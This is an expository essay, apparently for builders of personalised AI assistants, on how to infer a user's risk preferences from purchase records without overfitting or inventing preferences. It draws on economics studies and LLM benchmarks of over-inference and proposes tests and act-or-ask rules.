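The usual way to avoid reading noise as preference is to test a profile on choices that weren't used to fit it. A builder can fit the profile to a user's earlier choices, use it to predict the later ones, and check whether it does better than predicting what most people choose. One user rarely provides enough choices for a clear answer. If a profile predicts seven out of ten choices correctly, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the builder needs to run the test across many users.

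A longer log reduces overfitting, since a false rule about rain will soon fail, but it doesn't correct an error that affects every choice in the same way. Suppose the user's true caution score is 5, but a lender's rule adds 3 points to the score of each purchase the assistant sees. After 100 purchases, the average would be close to 8. The shrinkage formula would give an estimate of 7.9, with a 95% range of about 7.1 to 8.7, so the assistant would be confident in an estimate well above the true score.

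### Cautious about insurance, relaxed about shares

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A lottery ticket usually costs more than it pays on average, so in the exponential model only someone with a negative r would buy one for the money. Paying more for insurance than it returns on average requires a positive r. Giving extra weight to small probabilities could explain both purchases, and so could enjoying the lottery. Either way, an assistant that learned r from one kind of purchase would mispredict the other.

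*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) looked for consistency in the real choices of 12,752 employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa. The company introduced new benefits in 2004, and many staff had to make new choices. The researchers compared employees' choices of health, prescription drug, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance, and how they invested their 401(k) retirement contributions.

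Employees who took more risk than their colleagues with one kind of insurance tended to do so with the others. An employee's other insurance choices had about four times as much power to predict a given insurance choice as detailed demographic data did. Their 401(k) investments predicted their insurance choices much less well, though the link was stronger among older, better-paid and more financially sophisticated employees.

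This is good evidence that some caution carries over between similar decisions, but it concerns how people rank against their colleagues. Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for just over 30% of employees. Even that figure depends on letting the general level of caution differ between kinds of decision, as long as it shifts equally for everyone. In earlier work on car and home deductibles, Barseghyan and others rejected the hypothesis that a household's level of risk aversion stays the same between the two.

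Choosing the safest option also wasn't always a sign of caution. The most generous health plan cost employees about $1,017 more in premiums than the least generous one and covered about $1,416 more in expenses on average. A risk-neutral employee with average medical costs would have chosen it too.

For an assistant, it makes more sense to carry over a user's rank than their r. If a user is more cautious than 80% of people when buying car insurance, the assistant could tentatively expect them to be more cautious than average about home insurance too. It should rely on that rank much less when predicting which pension fund they would choose.

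To find out whether different tests of risk preference measure the same thing, Frey and colleagues gave people 39 of them in 2017 and looked for common factors behind the answers. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance. (*Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* describes the same result as about half.) Seven narrower factors, including health, traffic and financial risks, accounted for the rest. Choices between monetary lotteries formed their own factor, separate from financial risk taking.

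Scores on the general factor were stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the first and second scores of the 109 participants who took the tests again six months later. But each person's score required a large set of measures, and single behavioural tests were much less reliable.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

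| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| How willing people say they are to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| How often people say they do risky things | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in standard tasks, such as lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The reliability was 0.21 for insurance tasks, close to the 0.2 assumed for a single choice in the shrinkage example. Correlations between different kinds of measures were about 0.1 or less.

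Random error alone can't explain such weak agreement. If a self-rating with reliability 0.61 and a task with reliability 0.25 measured the same trait, their correlation should be about 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25. A correlation of 0.1 suggests that even error-free versions would correlate at only about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. An assistant that collected thousands of lottery choices might measure how the user chooses between lotteries very precisely and still learn little about how the user feels about risk in general.

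The tasks in the meta-analysis were mostly artificial, so a record of real purchases may be more reliable. It may be more like people's reports of how often they do risky things, whose reliability ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. But as Bagaïni and colleagues note, those reports also reflect opportunity, because people who own a car have more chances to drive dangerously.

### A few classes or a model for each user

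If single choices are this unreliable, a detailed model of each user may not be worth building. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with a few general risk classes and matching each user to one of them, which may work better than learning each user's preference individually.

In the shrinkage example, if the assistant could correctly sort users into the least cautious, middle and most cautious thirds, and gave everyone the average score for their third (about 2.8, 5 or 7.2), the mean squared error would fall from 4 to about 0.83. Estimating each user's score individually with the same accuracy would take at least 16 independent choices per user, and few people buy that many insurance policies in a decade. With only three profiles, a builder can also test each one thoroughly before release.

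Sorting users correctly is the difficult part. If the assistant put each user in the third where their first choice fell, the mean squared error would be about 5.0, worse than giving everyone the average. Broad classes don't remove noise, so they help only if the assistant assigns users to them using something more reliable than one or two purchases, such as a short questionnaire. But self-ratings agree poorly with choices, so a questionnaire that correctly captures how users describe themselves may still be a poor guide to what they would buy.

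Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue for learning. They distinguish an AI agent that acts as a proxy, which represents its user and should replicate the user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, which works within limits its developer has set. Broad classes suit the tool better than the proxy, since two users in the same class may want quite different things. Learning also lets a system model risk preferences without assuming that any one theory of them is true. That could matter for people who show the Allais pattern, because they would not fit classes defined by the curvature of a utility function.

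The approaches need very different amounts of data:

| Approach | Data about this user | Data about other people |
|---|---|---|
| One profile for everyone | None | What a typical user prefers |
| A few risk classes | Enough to assign a class reliably | How people in each class choose |
| An individual estimate with shrinkage | Several independent, active choices, with their menus and prices | The average, the variance between users and the size of the noise |
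| A learned model with no fixed theory of risk | Many choices in varied circumstances | A large set of similar records for training and testing |

Another way to offer classes would be to let people choose between AI models that take different amounts of risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured risk-taking in nine models and suggest that someone who wants a cautious agent could pick one with a cautious profile. The choice may be narrow, because they found that newer models tend to be close to risk-neutral, with Claude Opus 5 as an exception. They also warn that a model's answers to simple bets may not predict how it acts as an agent.

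A builder can combine classes with learning by using a class as the starting point for an individual estimate. For a user in the most cautious third, the assistant would shrink the estimate towards 7.2 instead of 5. The class would determine almost all of the estimate at first, and the user's own choices would count for more as they accumulated. If those choices kept pointing to a much lower score, the assistant should suspect it had put the user in the wrong class.

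## Leaving unexpressed preferences blank

An assistant that starts from a class average has an estimate for every user, including those whose past choices have no bearing on the current decision. Suppose the user weighed all five deductibles last year and bought the $500 one. Just before the policy runs out, the insurer withdraws that option and keeps the other four prices the same. Last year's choice doesn't show whether the user would now prefer the $1,000 deductible at $145 or the $250 one at $243.

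At a 5% chance of a claim, a person with an exponential utility curve is indifferent between those two options when r is about 0.0016. Last year's purchase put the user's r between about 0.00073 and 0.0045, so they could prefer either. This comparison is silent, meaning that the user's choices don't rank the two options. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a user's preferences as silent on alternatives the user never checked, but a comparison can also be silent when the user looked at both options and bought something else.

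### Which pairs a purchase ranks

Five deductibles make ten pairs. The purchase ranks four of those pairs, because it puts the $500 deductible above each of the others. The purchase alone doesn't rank the remaining four deductibles against each other, so they could be in any of 24 orders.

The assumptions behind r fill in part of this. At a 5% chance of a claim, anyone in the user's range prefers the $250 deductible to the $200 one, and the $200 one to the $100 one. That leaves three silent comparisons, all involving the $1,000 deductible:

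| If the user's r is | Order of the four remaining deductibles, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.00073 to 0.0016 | $1,000, $250, $200, $100 |
| 0.0016 to 0.0022 | $250, $1,000, $200, $100 |
| 0.0022 to 0.0025 | $250, $200, $1,000, $100 |
| 0.0025 to 0.0045 | $250, $200, $100, $1,000 |

A system that stored only the midpoint of the range, about 0.0026, would pick the last row. It would report that the user would rather pay $321 for the $100 deductible than $145 for the $1,000 one, although nothing in the record supports this.

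The user may have a clear preference between the $1,000 and $250 deductibles that no purchase has tested. Or they may be indifferent, or have no settled view because they find it hard to compare a sure cost with a possible bill. Economists usually exclude this last case by assuming that people can rank every pair. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes an alternative that Eliaz and Ok proposed in 2006, which weakens the usual consistency condition so that choices can fit preferences that leave some pairs unranked. Choosing A over B then shows only that the person didn't prefer B, not that they ranked A at least as high.

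A purchase record alone can't show whether a user is indifferent between two options or has a gap in their preferences. In the experiment reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could select several options from a menu. Those who selected every option received one at random, at no cost. Those who selected only some, and later switched to an option they had left out, lost part of their payment. An insurer's website accepts only one choice, so an assistant that reads its records should leave a comparison blank when the records don't settle it, rather than write "no preference".

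An observer can fill in some of the blanks by seeing more choices. *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that, under fairly general conditions, enough choices between two options can approximate a person's preference as closely as the observer wants. But the observer can't infer anything from a choice the person never made. The result also assumes that preferences respect some objective order, such as more money being better than less. An assistant can assume this too. If two insurers sell the same $500 policy for $187 and $180, the assistant can infer that the user would want the $180 one without having seen a past choice.

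### Storing a range with its evidence

Researchers who can't observe everything behind a choice sometimes report every preference value consistent with it. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* does this for households when it isn't known which options they considered. It assumes only that each household considered some minimum number of options, and calculates a region of possible risk preferences rather than a single estimate.

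A profile can do the same for one user. This is how part of it might look after the insurance purchase:

| Entry | Value | Evidence and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| r for car insurance deductibles | 0.00073 to 0.0045 | The $500 purchase, with its menu and prices; assumes a 5% chance of a claim, five options weighed and an exponential curve |
| $1,000 or $250 deductible, if $500 is unavailable | Blank | None |
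| The user's own estimate of the chance of a claim | Blank | None |
| Risk preference for retirement savings | Blank | None |

Linking each entry to its evidence lets the assistant correct the entry later. If the assistant finds a loan agreement that required a deductible of $500 or less, it can trace the range back to the insurance purchase and remove the lower limit. If the profile contained only the sentence "prefers moderate insurance cover", the assistant wouldn't know whether the loan agreement mattered.

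Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that extracts factual observations from a person's ChatGPT history, draws inferences from them, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77.2% of them accurate. They found another 10.2% both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. In one case, the system inferred an ongoing habit from a single request, and the participant wanted to reply that she had asked only once. In another, it attributed a detail from a job advertisement to the applicant who had pasted it in.

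Participants chose half of the inferences behind the 77.2% figure and the tool chose the rest for their sensitivity, so the figure isn't the accuracy of a whole profile. An inference can also be accurate without any evidence about the user. For example, most people are risk-averse, so a system that called everyone risk-averse would usually be right. Asking users whether a profile is accurate won't reveal whether evidence supports it.

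*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule. The rule doesn't count a value that the request already fixed as evidence about the user, keeps each claim linked to the choice it is based on, and leaves open any claim that the choices don't settle.

### How often language models fill the blanks

Unexpressed preferences are hard to leave blank if a language model writes the profile. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured the rate of what they call over-inference, in which a model makes claims about a user that go beyond the evidence.

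The MirageBench benchmark has 150 invented users. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, but the model being tested sees only three facts. For one user, the model is told that he works as a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. The model then does six tasks for the user. It writes a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chooses a $100 birthday gift, describes the user's home, and suggests what stresses them most.

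Twelve models from seven families made 143,616 claims about these users. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the twelve, sorted the claims into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user revealed | Someone who loved a day's climbing enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
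| Stereotype | Relies on what people in a group are supposedly like | A software engineer has a modern, functional home | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no support in the facts | A climber with a cat is looking for an adventurous partner | 31.1% |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference, even if they match the hidden profile. The over-inference rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. To check the judge, one person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's answers, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

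These categories may be too lenient for a risk profile. They would make it "reasonable" to call a traveller cautious after one request for a refundable ticket. That treats a single request as a habit, which is the same kind of mistake as calling someone a night owl after one late night.

Over-inference varied more by task than by model. It ranged from 27% for the birthday gift to 58% for the description of the user's home (59% in the paper's abstract). Some tasks are hard to do without making up details. Three facts about a job, a hobby and a cat aren't enough to describe a home, and a letter of recommendation has to mention achievements. But the published counts imply a rate of about 34% for the other four tasks combined, so those two tasks don't account for most of the over-inference.

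### Whether a model can check itself

One possible remedy is to have the model review its own claims before storing them. Sun and colleagues asked each model to list the claims it had just made and sort them into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge gave it the highest share. Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its own claims as over-inference, the highest self-reported share, while the judge's figure was 43%, near the middle of the group.

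Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the self-audits and the judge's figures was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. The evidence for this pattern is weak because the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the correlation shrinks to about −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which both reported very little over-inference. Still, a builder has no good reason to choose a model because its self-audits report little over-inference.

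Self-audits are more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Given one response from the half that the judge rated highest for over-inference and one from the other half, the self-audit correctly identified the worse response 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A builder could use self-audits to decide which profile entries to check first.

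Changing the request may help more. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and explain each inference, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. This measure differs slightly from over-inference, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But the result suggests asking for a list of inferences with reasons, instead of extracting a profile from something the model wrote for another purpose.

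A guess may stay in memory once it is stored there. In a pilot with two invented users and eight rounds of conversation, the number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 to 125, while the number in GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. The five models that added attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them per round. GPT-5.5 kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

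Two users are too few to estimate growth rates reliably. The instructions also encouraged entries to accumulate, because they told models to keep earlier ones unless a new message directly contradicted them. Although models were allowed to withdraw contradicted inferences, Sun and colleagues found no case of a model doing so.

MirageBench is only indirect evidence about the assistant in this example. The models it tested worked from facts that users stated, not from observed choices, and no task measured risk preference. A detailed purchase record might make a model more careful or give it more to overinterpret.

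### What may fill a blank about risk

The models in MirageBench often relied on the user's occupation when they lacked facts. When inferring risk preferences, models can rely on gender and age in the same way.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people, half of them women, and asked whether each person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, but only 24.5% of the men. For OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 90% and 16%.

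Liu and colleagues regard these answers as reasonable because studies have found women to be more risk-averse on average. But a difference between averages doesn't justify giving almost every woman the same label. The people were also invented, so there were no true risk preferences to check the answers against. Another language model wrote their descriptions, which contained much more than gender. One of the men, for example, follows the stock market and is interested in day trading. Some of the gap may come from stereotypes in the descriptions rather than from the models that classified them.

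The labels agreed with the models' choices in a simple investment task. When dividing $10 between a fund of American shares and government bonds, both models put more into shares for the men than for the women. But the difference almost disappeared in a harder task. Liu and colleagues had the models choose between gambles and certain amounts on behalf of the same people, then fitted a curve to the choices. When the gambles involved gains, Llama's curve implied risk-seeking and was almost identical for men and women (1.218 and 1.219, where anything above 1 is risk-seeking). An assistant built on such a model could label a user risk-averse and then choose for her as if she enjoyed risk.

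Liu and colleagues trained the models on statements that matched the labels from the first test, so that the models' choices would fit each person better. This moved the fitted curves in the intended direction, but it has a drawback for a real user because the training treats a model's guess about a person as the correct answer.

If a model has no information about the user, it may fall back on its own default risk preference. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, told three models to suppose they were individual investors and gave each one a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times. GPT-4o's average risk score was 24.68, in the moderately aggressive range. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 20.00 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 19.68, both in the moderate range.

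One added fact could change the score a lot. GPT-4o's average fell from 29.86 for an investor in their twenties to 19.87 for one in their fifties. Telling it that the investor had no experience brought the score down to 9.64, lower than the 11.42 it gave when told that the investor was risk-averse. The other two models showed the same pattern. This is partly because the questionnaire includes questions about investment knowledge and past investments as well as willingness to take risk. But an assistant that stored the total as a risk preference would confuse being new to investing with disliking risk.

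These models are old, and their successors may have different defaults. A questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that six small models all scored "average" on a 13-question test of risk tolerance without instructions about risk. The researchers then fitted utility curves to the same models' choices between lotteries. The kind of curve that fitted best varied between models, and each model's best curve predicted between 60% and 94% of its choices. They warn against interpreting a fitted curve before checking that it predicts well.

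None of these studies tested an assistant with a real user's purchase history, so they show what a model could put in a blank but not how often it would. A builder can get some idea of how often this happens by running the same record through two different models. If the models report different risk preferences for the user, at least part of what they reported came from a model rather than the record.

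### Using a default without recording it

An assistant sometimes has to choose between options when the user hasn't expressed a preference. If the policy expires tonight and the user doesn't answer, the assistant has to guess which of the four remaining deductibles to pick. It can use a default, as long as it doesn't record the default as the user's preference.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using population averages as a default, then improving it based on the user's own choices. They worry that using averages for narrower groups, such as women or men, means stereotyping people instead of treating them as individuals, even though those averages might be more accurate. They also suggest that taking too much risk for someone may be morally worse than taking too little, in which case the best default would be more cautious than the average user.

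Suppose the assistant follows that reasoning and buys the $250 deductible. If it logs this as an ordinary purchase, it will be treating its own guess as evidence about the user. Next year it will infer that the user preferred the $250 deductible to the $1,000 one, and it will narrow the range for r to between 0.0016 and 0.0045. If the user's r is really 0.001, that range excludes it, and the user would find the $250 policy about $30 worse than the $1,000 one.

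Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. For risky choices, a builder should add a fourth label for defaults, with their source. The renewal would then appear in the record as the assistant's choice, and the range for r would not change.

Shrinkage needs similar care. In the earlier example, a user whose first choice scored 8 for caution got an estimate of 5.6, but the population average had 80% of the weight in that estimate. The assistant can act on 5.6, but the profile should also keep the original score and the number of choices behind it, so that nobody mistakes the estimate for a preference the user has shown.

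The figures reported by Sun and colleagues suggest that models could stop over-inferring and still personalise their answers. About 58% of the models' claims were grounded or reasonable, and for the birthday gift the share was 73%. Sun and colleagues argue instead that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, because most of what the models wrote was inference. But an assistant could suggest a bag of climbing chalk without inventing anything about the user, or buy a sensible insurance policy without claiming to know how the user feels about risk.

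### A placebo test

A builder can check whether a system invents risk preferences by giving it records that contain none. Any preference the system then reports must come from somewhere other than the user.

The records should look like real ones, with ordinary menus, prices and dates. Only the way the choice came about is different:

| Record | What the system should report |
|---|---|
| A name, age and occupation, but no choices | No risk preference |
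| A purchase from a menu with one option | No risk preference |
| A $500 deductible, with a loan agreement that rules out anything higher | No lower limit on r |
| An option that the website had preselected, which a simulated user always accepts | No risk preference |
| Options that a computer picked at random | A risk preference only as often as chance would produce one |

The builder then counts the preferences the system reports, including phrases in a written profile such as "likes to play it safe" and "plans carefully around money." For the first kind of record, the builder can change only the name from a man's to a woman's, which will show whether the system relies on gender. For preselected options, the builder can vary the website's default. If the reported preference changes with it, the system is treating inaction as a choice.

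Random choices need a different standard because some will look like a pattern. Suppose a system sees ten choices between a safer and a riskier option and reports a preference if at least eight go the same way. It would report a preference 10.9% of the time for a user who chose by flipping a coin. A stricter rule reduces these false reports but misses more people who have a preference. The last column below shows how often each rule would identify a cautious user who takes the safer option 80% of the time.

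| Choices in the same direction needed to report a preference | Random choosers given a preference | Cautious users identified |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 10.9% | 67.8% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 2.1% | 37.6% |
| All 10 | 0.2% | 10.7% |

The builder should also test the system on simulated users with known risk preferences. Otherwise, a system that never reported a preference would get a perfect score.

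The menus also affect the test. Most of the five deductibles look like cautious choices, so a system that infers a preference from each purchase would classify most random buyers as cautious. The test also needs many records, because a system that reports no preferences for 20 placebo users could still make false reports for as many as 14% of such users.

If the loan agreement that constrained the user's choice is missing from the record, even a careful system will probably read the $500 purchase as caution. Running the test with and without the agreement separates two sources of error. False reports with the agreement present come from how the system draws inferences, and any additional ones without it come from the gap in the record.

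The builder should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, since a new model may fill the same blanks differently.

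## Deciding when to act on the profile and when to ask

Even a profile that passes these tests will contain ranges and blanks, and the assistant still has to make decisions with it. A simple rule is to act if the same action is best for every value in the inferred range, and otherwise to ask the user.

Suppose the user is buying a laptop that has a 5% chance of needing a $600 repair, and the shop sells a warranty that would pay for it. With the exponential utility curve used so far, the most a person would pay for the warranty is

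(1/r) ln[0.95 + 0.05 exp(600r)]

The insurance purchase put the user's r between about 0.00073 and 0.0045. The warranty would be worth about $37 to the user at the lower end and about $117 at the upper end.

| Price of the warranty | Best choice if r is 0.00073 | Best choice if r is 0.0045 | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $60 | Decline | Buy | Ask |
| $150 | Decline | Decline | Decline |

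The $25 warranty costs less than the expected repair cost of $30 (a 5% chance of a $600 bill), so even a risk-neutral person would buy it. The $150 warranty costs more than the most cautious user in the range would pay. For the $60 warranty, the best choice switches from declining to buying at r ≈ 0.0023, which is inside the range, so the profile can't determine whether the user should buy it.

The assistant only has to check the two ends of the range here, because the amount a person would pay rises with r. If the options can't be ordered from riskiest to safest, the assistant also has to check the values in between, because one option may be best at both ends and another in the middle.

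The rule also depends on the assumptions behind the range for r. If the user might have estimated the chance of a car insurance claim at anywhere from 5% to 10%, the lower limit on r falls to −0.00026 and the warranty's minimum value to them falls to $28. The decisions at $25 and $150 stay the same. But if the user may have overlooked the $1,000 deductible, r has no lower limit, and a user with r below about −0.00066 would turn down the warranty even at $25.

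Applied strictly, the rule would then require the assistant to ask about a warranty that nearly everyone should buy. Only 6% to 15% of the participants in Holt and Laury's experiments were risk-seeking at all. A builder can reasonably leave extreme values out of the range, as long as the profile labels that limit as an assumption about people in general. If the profile stores probabilities instead of firm limits, the builder can let the assistant act when, say, 95% of the probability favours the same action.

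Questions also take up the user's time. At a price of $40, the most cautious user in the range would buy the warranty and the least cautious would not, but buying it would cost the least cautious user only about $3 more than it is worth to them. At $110, declining would cost the most cautious user about $7. If the builder has the assistant ask only when a question could prevent a mistake of more than $10, it would ask at prices between about $47 and $107 and decide for itself at other prices.

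### What to ask

The assistant can ask the user about the $60 warranty: "The warranty costs $60. About 1 in 20 of these laptops needs a repair costing around $600. Do you want the warranty?"

This question gives the odds, so the assistant has less need to guess what the user believes about them. It also concerns a real purchase, so the user has a reason to think about the answer. The answer also helps with later decisions. On the same assumptions as before, a yes implies that r is between 0.0023 and 0.0045, and a no implies that it is between 0.00073 and 0.0023. After a no, the assistant could decline a $90 warranty against the same risk without asking again.

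A more general question can help when the assistant knows almost nothing about the user. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analysed the German survey mentioned earlier, in which 22,019 people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0.

People might give a low number because they think the world is dangerous, not because they dislike risk. To check this, the researchers put the same question to another 450 people and then had them choose between a lottery worth €150 on average and various guaranteed payments. The lottery used real money and had known odds, so differences in belief couldn't explain the choices. People who said they were more willing to take risks required a larger guaranteed payment to give up the lottery. This held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, height and many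 other characteristics.

In the large survey, the general question also predicted whether people held shares, played sport, were self-employed or smoked. Questions about a particular area of life predicted behaviour in that area better than the general question did. A one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to take financial risks was associated with a 34% higher probability of holding shares, and the same increase for career risks was associated with a 43% higher probability of self-employment.

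These links are good evidence that the answers mean something, but weaker evidence about any one person. With 22,000 people, a researcher can detect a tendency that would often mislead an assistant if it applied that tendency to one user. People also reported their own behaviour, and someone who smokes may call themselves a risk-taker because they smoke. The answer also has no units, so a 4 indicates which broad risk class might suit a user, but not whether $60 is too much for a warranty.

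### Why imaginary lotteries are a poor substitute

A builder might prefer a test that produces a number directly. The best-known one comes from Holt and Laury, who gave people a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both and rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one after that. Someone who switches later is risk-averse, and the row where they switch gives a range for how risk-averse they are.

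Clatterbuck and colleagues show how a travel assistant could use the same idea. It might offer one itinerary with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, and another with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so choosing the first suggests caution. The assistant could then change the numbers until the user switched to the other itinerary.

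Asking users to choose between imaginary lotteries is not a reliable way to learn their risk preferences, because people answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. Holt and Laury found that participants were more risk-averse when they played for real money. Raising the stakes made these participants more cautious still, but it did not have this effect on those answering hypothetical questions. An assistant that relied on the hypothetical answers would therefore tend to take too much risk for its users, especially with large sums.

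Different tests also rank people's caution in different orders, so a builder can't fix the problem by adding a constant to every score. In an earlier version of their study, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005) asked people how much of an imaginary €100,000 prize they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve in two years. The answers did not predict some of the risky behaviours that the general question predicted.

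*Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes in the Lab* (2014) compares Holt and Laury's task with a questionnaire based on the German survey. The two measures were uncorrelated. When the same people took both again a year later, their questionnaire scores correlated at 0.78 with their first scores, while the task showed almost no stability. In their meta-analysis, Bagaïni and colleagues also found that self-ratings were much more reliable than standard tasks.

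Clatterbuck and colleagues advise builders who use hypothetical choices anyway to keep them broad, limit them to the kind of decision the assistant will make, and make them resemble real decisions. The warranty question goes further because it is a real decision.

### Following a choice with a question

An assistant can also ask about something the user has just done. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose combining observed choices with the user's feedback on them. After watching a trade, for example, the assistant could ask how satisfied the user was with it or which of two trades they thought was better.

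Asking the user about a choice is a sensible way to recover some of what a log leaves out, but the assistant should ask before anyone knows how the choice turned out. A user who is asked about a trade after the share price has dropped will probably be dissatisfied, even if they would take the same risk again.

It should also ask why the user made the choice, since their satisfaction doesn't reveal the reason. After the insurance purchase, it could ask, "What made you choose the $500 deductible?" The user might answer that the lender required it, or that they never saw the $1,000 option. Either answer removes the lower limit on r.

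A question that mentions the user's supposed preference can bias the answer. For example, one sample question from Clatterbuck and colleagues begins "Given your preference for lower risk" and then offers a flight with a longer layover. A user who isn't especially cautious may go along with the description, and the assistant would then count its own suggestion as evidence. A better question would describe both flights without mentioning the supposed preference.

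### How well models ask

Language models don't always ask about the right thing. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four models on requests for advice from simulated users, each of whom had one to three preferences they hadn't mentioned. The topics included personal finance, shopping and restaurants for travellers. The model could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and wrote a new recommendation after each answer. Another model judged whether that recommendation satisfied all the hidden preferences.

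Across these conversations and two related tasks, success rates ranged from 32% to 98%. Users with more hidden preferences were generally harder to satisfy and required more questions.

One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then about formality, and found the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals before it asked about dietary restrictions in its fifth question. Users can lose patience if a model asks several questions about one topic before it gets to what matters.

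The models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. But the test was easier than a real conversation. The simulated users had fixed preferences and answered truthfully, and the judge ended the conversation as soon as a recommendation was right, whereas a real assistant has to work out for itself when it has asked enough. Under the act-or-ask rule, an assistant advising on a risky choice can stop asking once the same option is best for every remaining value of r.

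### How users react to what an assistant has inferred

Another approach is to show users their profile and let them correct it. People seem quite willing to look at it. In the ChatGPT study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants were mostly curious about the inferences, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants most disliked inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Comfort averaged 1.74 for these 23 inferences, and 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. When an inference surprised them, participants often objected to how the system could have known it. Even among the 166 accurate inferences, participants thought 23 were not worth the system knowing.

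This is a reason for an assistant to mention its evidence when it checks a risk preference with the user. "You chose a $500 deductible last year" is less likely to surprise a user than "You are cautious with money", and it is easier to correct. Monteiro and colleagues didn't compare the two wordings, so this is only a plausible extension of their results.

Participants' comfort with an inference also depended on who would use it and for what. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI platform would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it, and 2.34 when outside services would use it to act on participants' behalf. An assistant should therefore get permission before passing a user's risk preference to an insurer's or a broker's software, even if the user is happy for the assistant to know it.

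Some participants wanted to correct mistakes, while others wanted to keep an accurate inference but restrict its use. Users need to be able to do both, and their corrections have to take effect. In Google's system they sometimes don't.

### Why a user's approval is weak evidence

Users may approve of a profile that represents them badly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help design AI agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their answers to a survey about their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and answered three test questions. They then saw how their agent had answered the same questions. If the agent had got their view badly wrong, the system updated the description and tried again.

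Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave the people and their agents a new set of scenarios, agreement between them ranged from almost none to complete.

The agents' mistakes followed a pattern. People sometimes chose neither side, while the agents always took one, usually more strongly than people did. The agents' answers were also much more alike than the people's. In a scenario about slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its owner disagreed about whether to support the idea, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, which nobody had told the agents. No participant could have noticed the pattern, because each saw only their own agent.

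Corrections didn't always hold in new scenarios. One participant opposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy rate for people who struggle with their bills, and the system added this to the description. The agent then opposed a new plan that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about the plan.

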